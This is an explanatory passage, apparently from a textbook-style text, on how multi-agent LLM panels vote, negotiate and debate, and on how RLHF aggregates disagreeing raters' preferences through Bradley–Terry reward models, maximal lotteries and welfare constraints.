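DPOP requires agents that can assign a number to every combination. Language models can instead negotiate in ordinary language, and *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested how the voting rule affects the result. Three GPT-4o-mini agents worked together for ten rounds, exchanging messages, making proposals and voting in each round. The researchers compared six rules and ran each task 100 times.

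In the first task, the agents divided 100 units each of three goods. Each agent cared most about a different good and tried to maximise its own benefit. Under a rule that required unanimity, the agents usually failed to agree, and kept the previous allocation in 93% of rounds. Their total benefit after ten rounds averaged 48% of the maximum, compared with 77% to 80% under the other five rules. Unanimity gave the most equal results, with the worst-off agent getting 88% as much as the best-off one, compared with 58% to 67% under the other rules. But equal results did not require a low total benefit in this task. Dividing every good equally would have reached 63% of the maximum, and giving each agent 80 units of its favourite good and 10 of each of the others would have reached 100%, with all three agents benefiting equally.

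In the second task, the agents predicted how many stars out of five a person had given a film, with the relevant data split between them. After ten rounds, the average error was 0.76 stars when each agent could spread points over the proposals, 0.86 under majority rule and 0.88 under unanimity. This task has a correct answer, like the one in which nine models checked code.

### The jury theorem

The classic argument for voting on questions with a correct answer is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. There are two possible answers and an odd number n of voters, who each choose one. Every voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the voters err independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right is then

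P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. As n grows, P approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 30% of the time, a majority of nine is right in just 10% of cases.

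These probabilities apply before anyone sees the votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall, but in only 84.5% of the cases where they split 8 to 6. Once the votes are known, the probability that the majority is right depends only on the margin, so an 8–6 split is as convincing as two advisers who agree. A system that reports "the panel's answer" without the margin leaves out useful information.

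### Copies make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption AI agents are most likely to violate. Suppose copies of one model answer ordinary questions correctly 90% of the time, but one question in five contains a trap that lowers this to 20%. A single copy is right 76% of the time. A majority vote of three copies is right 79.8% of the time, and adding more copies hardly helps, because a large vote gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the error rate of a very large vote equals the share of questions on which a shared cause pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. If the trap lowered accuracy only to 60%, a large enough vote would still get nearly all the trap questions right.

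Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly AI agents' errors are correlated. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected claims, solutions to mathematical problems, programs and answers to tricky questions. When one model answered the same question several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, with a median of 1.00 on a scale where 0 means independent. Between models from different families, the correlation was still about 0.6. In their simplest mathematical model, if each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a vote among infinitely many agents would still be wrong 14% of the time.

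This can also be expressed as the number of independent votes a panel is worth, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, so the panel was worth 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2 votes. Kohli's measure gives lower numbers than Li and Hai's, and the two results are roughly consistent. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while a majority of independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

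Part of that shortfall may not be error, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. If the models agree on a reasonable minority reading, Kohli counts this as a shared mistake. But the panel was also worth only two votes in a separate test of choosing the better of two responses.

Repeated answers from one model can still be useful on other kinds of questions. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on arithmetic problems. It was right 81% of the time alone and 99% when five copies voted, probably because the wrong votes were split among many different sums, so the right answer could win without a majority. In a choice between approving and rejecting, all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

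### Stopping a vote early

Even when a panel improves accuracy, running nine models costs more than running one. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stops the vote once the leading answer is ahead by more than the number of votes still to come. That answer is then a necessary winner, in the sense used in the section on collecting preferences. EMS first asks the five models that have agreed most often with the final result on similar questions, then adds others one at a time if needed.

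The researchers tested this with nine different models on five sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Models asked | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 84.8 | 1 | 468 |
| All nine vote | 87.0 | 9 | 7,381 |
| Five random models vote | 85.6 | 5 | 4,065 |
| Stop early, random order | 87.0 | 6.3 | 5,121 |
| EMS | 87.0 | 5.8 | 4,123 |

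More than two thirds of the saving in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) comes from the stopping rule alone, which needs no record of past performance. The saving is smaller on difficult questions. On school mathematics, 90% of votes ended after five models, but on graduate-level science only 33% did.

The stopping rule should always give the same winner as a full vote, but the paper reports seven science questions, out of 198, where EMS stopped on a wrong answer that a full vote would have corrected. This can't happen if the models' answers stay the same, so the two votes may have used different runs. EMS also treats agreement with the majority as a sign of reliability. It therefore puts a model that is often right when the others are wrong last in the query order, and may never query it.

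### Voting or discussion

Agents can also read each other's answers and revise their own before they decide. Choi and colleagues compared this kind of discussion with a simple vote by five copies of a model on seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of discussion 73.8%. The whole difference came from the arithmetic test, and the two methods were practically equal on the other six. With a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, voting was ahead by about 2 points even when the arithmetic test was excluded.

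Choi and colleagues explain the result by modelling discussion as drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an agent's belief is an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. Hearing an answer from an equally informed agent is like drawing a ball and returning it with another of the same colour. The share of right balls rises to 8/11 with probability 0.7 and falls to 7/11 with probability 0.3, so on average it stays at 70%. Discussion makes the agents more alike but no more accurate. The model assumes that agents only count each other's answers. If they can recognise a good argument, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones.

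A fair comparison of discussion and voting has to give both the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Three agents discussing for three rounds averaged 84.4% on four tests, while nine independent answers followed by a vote averaged 84.8%. A single answer averaged 80.4%. Discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because the agents kept rereading each other's messages, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. In an earlier version of the comparison, discussion scored 1.8 points lower than voting, but only because some transcripts were too long for the models to read in full.

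In other studies, the agents discuss in both conditions but reach a decision differently. In a consensus procedure, they continue until enough of them agree, and in a voting procedure, they vote after a fixed number of rounds. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that voting was 13.2 points better on reasoning tests and consensus 2.8 points better on knowledge tests. The first figure depends heavily on a set of murder mysteries, where voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. This gap disappeared with a larger model that followed the instructions properly, so it is weak evidence about reasoning. A more useful finding is that accuracy on one test rose by 3.3 points when every agent wrote a first draft before seeing the others' answers.

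*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures on 264 questions about Japanese law, using three agents that ran the same model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | One agent | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

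Consensus worked better than voting for the two larger models, while voting worked better for the two smaller ones, which tended to adopt whichever answer came first. But the strongest and weakest models both did best without discussion. A 2-point difference is only about five questions, and all these models are much weaker than current ones.

Discussion has a clearer advantage over voting when the agents can produce something better than any of their first answers, because a vote can only choose among answers that already exist. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared the two methods on creative writing. Discussion scored 85.6 for quality and voting 79.2, but discussion made the results less varied.

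### Better rules or more varied agents

The choice of rule matters most when agents have conflicting interests, because it determines who gets what. When agents are looking for a correct answer, a better rule helps mainly if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If approving a faulty program is four times as bad as rejecting a sound one, a panel should require more than a bare majority for approval. Li and Hai set the number of approvals each panel needed based on its past error rates and how bad each mistake was. This reduced the average loss on new cases by 13% compared with majority voting, and by 16% when they also accounted for the correlations.

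No rule can do much about mistakes that the agents share. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and estimating each one's typical errors, and closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the panel knew the answers, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often.

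Such a panel needs agents that make different mistakes, and giving them different names or instructions does not ensure this. Ferreira and colleagues found that giving agents contrasting personalities lowered accuracy. When they combined models from different developers, a team's accuracy depended on how good its members were rather than on how much they differed. Giving the agents different information may work better. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers used the same model to identify speakers at council meetings, but each received different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate, higher than any of the three alone. A designer can test a panel in advance by comparing its majority vote with its best member on questions with known answers.

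Adding more models also can't make up for asking too few people. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) had models read 474 reviews of four London restaurants and pick the one the reviewers liked best. With ten runs per review, the variance in the winner's lead from rerunning the models was at most 4.3% of the variance from drawing a different sample of reviewers. The models' readings were stable, but neither the reviews nor the reviewers' own star ratings established a clear winner.

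## Training a model on the judgements of many people

People ask chatbots too many different questions for developers to collect preferences about every answer in advance, so developers have people judge a sample of answers and train the model on those judgements. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the raters disagree, the training has to combine their preferences, even if nobody has chosen a rule for doing so.

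### From comparisons to scores

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

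Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(y) is the score of response y, the predicted share of raters who prefer y to z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The best fit is the set of scores that makes the raters' actual choices most probable.

A short proof shows how this fit settles disagreements. For a single prompt, let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z. The Borda score of y, written as a share rather than in points, is the average of P(y, z) over the responses z that raters might see next to y.

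1. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can improve the result. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation: the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z equals the average of P(y, z), which is the Borda score of y.
2. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. This function is the same for every response, and it always increases with t.
3. The Borda score of y is therefore f(r(y)). One response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

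The proof idealises the training by assuming that every response has its own score, which the fit can change without affecting any other score. It also assumes that the developer knows the true share for every pair, that both responses in a pair come from the same pool, and that a best fit with finite scores exists. In practice, raters compare only a few pairs, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged.

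### A reworded answer that changes the winner

Suppose a user asks when to visit the coast. Response A recommends May, B recommends June, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If A and B are the only responses, A wins with 60%. The table shows the result when C is added.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
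|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | **0.7** |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B now comes first because everybody prefers it to C, although nobody has changed their mind about May and June. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 0.31 points above A, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, but the actual figure is 40%.

Further training can magnify the error. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each response y by e^(β·r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r(y) is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the model starts with equal probabilities, then with β = 1 it gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With β = 10, it gives B about 95% of the time.

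Many developers first replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted model's ranking then follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. A wins under this rule because it beats both other responses. But a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed a different remedy, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40 and a third answer D by 55 to 45, while B beats D by 70 to 30. A's average share of the vote is 0.575 and B's is 0.55. If a second version of D is added and raters are evenly split between the two versions, the averages become 0.567 and 0.6, so B overtakes A. With the weighting, the two versions share the weight that D had alone, and A stays ahead.

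The weighting does not necessarily make A win in the May and June example. The proof that it works assumes that preferences change gradually between similar responses, so raters should be almost evenly split between B and C. In the example, they all prefer B. If A has half of the total weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still wins by 0.575 to 0.55, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The developer also has to choose how to measure similarity. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close by one measure and far apart by another.

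### Reversing a unanimous preference

Unlike the Borda count, a real reward model can put y below z even if everybody prefers y, because its scores all depend on the same parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for linear reward models, which add up a response's features with fixed weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a case that needs only one rater. Here it is with numbers filled in, and with detail and politeness as the two features, measured relative to response b:

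| Response | Detail | Politeness | Rater's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.094 |

The rater gives detail a weight of 0.5 and politeness a weight of 1, so prefers c to b. The reward model may use any two weights whose squares add up to 1. Weights of 0.447 for detail and 0.894 for politeness would get all three comparisons right, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives about 0.998 and 0.055, which puts c below b. The fit favours large score differences in the right direction as well as correct rankings. Two of the three comparisons involve a and depend almost entirely on detail, so detail gets nearly all the weight.

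Without a limit, the weights could grow until the model predicted every comparison correctly. Disagreement among raters acts as a limit, because a large score difference on a disputed comparison fits one side's choices very badly.

More flexible reward models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, within certain bounds on the parameters. Each proof fixes the size of the reward model, then constructs an example with enough responses to make it fail, which takes eight responses for a polynomial of degree two. The proofs therefore do not show how often a large reward model would fail on real data.

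In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often linear reward models reverse majority preferences, using rankings from the Habermas machine experiments. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. On samples of 500 cases, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Reversing a unanimous preference is harder to excuse, since a majority may be only three people against two, and even an ideal Borda count does not follow every majority.

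A developer can also try to prevent reversals by choosing which responses people compare. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all equally large and spread evenly over every direction in the feature space. Even then, the fit can contradict majority preferences that form a consistent ranking. Such even coverage would be hard to get from responses written by a language model, because these tend to cluster around a few ideas.

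### What comparisons cannot show

A reward model could reproduce every comparison and still fail to capture how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose one person in ten values y 10 points more than z, while the other nine each value z 0.22 points more than y. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, y wins half of the comparisons, as it would if all ten were indifferent. But choosing y gives the group about 8 points more in total than choosing z. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal this difference.

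*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much can be lost in this way. Distortion is the highest possible average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 5 means that, in that case, people get on average a fifth of the value they could have had. Each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and a number η describes how reliably choices follow values. With η = 10, somebody whose value for y is 0.1 higher than for z picks y 73% of the time.

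Halpern and colleagues bound the distortion for large η. Without the penalty for changing the language model, Bradley–Terry training has a distortion of at least about η and at most a constant times η². If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. More reliable raters make the worst case worse, because a reliable rater who barely prefers y chooses it almost as consistently as one who badly needs it. The loss on ordinary data may be much smaller than in these worst cases.

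Asking each rater for slightly more information helps the developer learn how preferences differ between people. Suppose y is worth 2 to everybody, while z is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the Nash product is higher for y. With one comparison per rater, the developer sees an even split and cannot tell this group from one in which everybody is indifferent. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is, and the developer can then apply any welfare rule. Asking for the best of three responses can also work, and the time a rater takes to choose may indicate how strong the preference is. All these methods need assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features or how people make choices. Richer reports also give strategic raters more opportunity to exaggerate (see the section on misreported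 preferences).

### Learning a lottery

A single score per response always produces a ranking, so it cannot represent a majority cycle. An example of such a cycle is when 60% of people prefer the coast to the town, 65% prefer the town to the mountains, and 70% prefer the mountains to the coast.

A maximal lottery gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other response or lottery beats it on average. In this example, it recommends the coast with probability 3/9, the town with 4/9 and the mountains with 2/9. Against a model that always recommends the coast, people prefer the lottery's answer with probability 3/9 × 0.5 + 4/9 × 0.4 + 2/9 × 0.7 = 0.5, counting identical answers as ties. The result is also 0.5 against a model that always recommends the town or one that always recommends the mountains.

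Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. The developer fits a model that predicts which of any two responses people would prefer, without giving each response a score. The developer then trains the language model against versions of itself, rewarding each version for producing the response that people are predicted to prefer. For one prompt with a short list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is exactly the maximal lottery, which achieves the lowest possible distortion, about η/2. With the penalty, this distortion guarantee still holds relative to models that have moved no further from the starting model.

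In the May and June example, this method always recommends May, and adding C makes no difference. But the 40% who prefer June never get their answer, because a Condorcet winner gets all the probability in the lottery. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, but near copies can, however close they are. For open-ended text, training only approaches the solution. If there is a cycle, a user who asks the same question twice may get different advice, which is more acceptable for advice about holidays than about medicines.

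### Total welfare as a linear problem

If the developer knows who made each judgement, the training can aim directly at people's welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to do this if everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same known features. The method describes a model by its impact, a list with one number per feature:

impact = average over questions of (p − ½) × (features of option 1 − features of option 2),

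where p is the probability that the model picks option 1. To get a person's welfare, one multiplies each number by that person's weight for the feature and adds up the results. Zero means that the model does no better for that person than random answers. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters but a linear function of the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex set. Finding the highest total welfare is therefore a linear problem.

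Suppose half of the questions offer a choice between a blunt and a tactful answer, and the other half between a detailed and a brief one. Ana's weights are 4 for bluntness and 0 for detail, and Cai's are −2 and 1. The impact on bluntness, x, and the impact on detail, y, each lie between −¼ and ¼. Ana's welfare is 4x, Cai's is −2x + y, and the total is 2x + y. The total is highest when the model is always blunt and always detailed. Ana's welfare is then 1 and Cai's is −0.25, which is lower than the 0 Cai would get from random answers.

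The developer can now require that nobody's welfare falls below 0. The best solution is then x = ⅛ and y = ¼, so the model is blunt in 75% of the answers where it has the choice. Ana's welfare is 0.5 and Cai's is 0, and the total falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The same method can set a floor for a group or maximise the welfare of the worst-off person. A floor works by giving extra weight to the people it protects, and here Cai's weight doubles.

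The framework also describes ordinary training, which pools all judgements without recording who made them. If the training questions are typical of those in use, the pooled model gives everyone the same average welfare as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. (This applies to a model that reproduces how often raters choose each option. A model that training has pushed strongly towards the highest score behaves differently.)

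The researchers tested the framework on people's choices about who should get a kidney, where to send donated food, which chatbot response is better, and whom to save in an unavoidable accident. The last column shows how much lower total welfare is when a randomly chosen person decides than with the best possible model.

| Choices about | Comparisons per person | New choices predicted correctly | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
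|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 57 | 74.5% | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Accidents | 69 | 60.1% | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. It also indicates how much is lost through pooled training when the raters are very consistent, since such training then amounts to letting a random rater decide. In the chatbot data, which covers 2,387 people, pooled training, a random decider and even the model with the highest total welfare all left some people worse off than random answers would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because meeting the wishes of a small number of people made everyone else worse off.

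The accident figures are the least reliable. The fitted preferences predicted only 60% of new choices, and their average log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, was 1.005. Giving every option a 50% chance would have scored 0.693, and lower is better. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore be noise.

The assumption of weighted sums seems to matter less in these data. Adding squared features to the preferences clearly improved the predictions only for kidneys, and ignoring the squares when choosing the model reduced welfare by at most 4% in any of the four cases. But the method still needs a fixed list of features that captures what people care about, and the developer has to know roughly which questions users will ask and decide how high the floors should be.

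### Principles chosen by the public

People can also agree on written principles instead of judging individual responses. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses using a list of principles, and these comparisons replace many of the human ones. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 paper by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes a model trained on principles that about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on.

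This involves two rounds of aggregation. In the first, the public chooses the principles by an ordinary vote on a list of statements. A method such as equal shares can keep the majority from choosing all of them. In the second, the principles have to be combined whenever they favour different responses. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter in this round. Unanimity is a more realistic test here than with human raters, because three principles agree on a comparison far more often than a thousand people do. But the fitting problem remains, so a response can still get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

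The vote on the principles does not settle how to resolve conflicts between them in the second round. Suppose 90% of the public approve "respect people's own choices" and 90% approve "protect people from harm". If a user asks for help with a dangerous diet, the principles conflict, and the votes do not show which should come first. Either the model that compares the responses has to choose, or the developer has to set an order of priority. Principles that a minority succeeds in getting adopted may also have little effect if they rarely apply or are usually outweighed by others.

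The public could vote on difficult cases as well as on principles, which would show how people want such conflicts resolved. Written principles still have the advantage that anyone can read them and object to one, which nobody can do with the parameters of a reward model.

### Learned scores and explicit constraints

The three friends could write constraints for their trip because it has only two variables, each with two values. Nobody can list all the variables that make an explanation good or a reply tactful, but people can usually recognise a good explanation or a tactful reply when they see it. A reward model trained on these judgements can score responses that no rater has seen, which a table of constraints cannot do.

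The drawback is that a score doesn't show the judgements behind it. A middling score can mean that everyone finds a response acceptable or that half the raters love it and half hate it. Cai's exam would be a single hard constraint in a scheduling program, and anyone could check that the program enforces it. A reward model would learn about the exam from only a few judgements among thousands, and a response that ignored it could still score highest by doing well on everything else. Requirements that must always hold therefore belong in a separate check, like the program that checks every reply in the system by Fan and colleagues.

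Nasipuri and colleagues combine the two approaches by writing unanimous and majority preferences as constraints on the learned scores. If everybody, or a majority, prefers a to b, then a must score higher than b by a fixed margin. When majority preferences form a cycle, the program drops enough of them to break it, but never drops a unanimous preference. A linear score often cannot meet all the remaining constraints, so each response also gets its own correction, which a solver keeps small. One version also penalises the linear part for every constraint it fails to meet without the corrections.

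With the corrections, the scores satisfy every constraint. But a new response has no correction, so only the linear part is useful after training. On the Habermas machine data, this part reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the other majority preferences, compared with 2.2% and 22.7% for the Bradley–Terry fit. This comparison favours the program, which is designed to satisfy the same preferences that the test counts. The figures don't show whether the program would also predict people's opinions of new statements better.

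A chatbot often doesn't need one answer for everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that fit several reward models to groups with different views, and show each user several answers or the one that suits them. Other systems adapt the scores to each person from a handful of judgements. These approaches avoid much of the aggregation, but they can also narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. They don't help when the answer affects other people, as in choosing who gets a kidney. For such decisions, the developer should at least record which rater made each judgement, because pooled data cannot show whom a welfare floor would need to protect.
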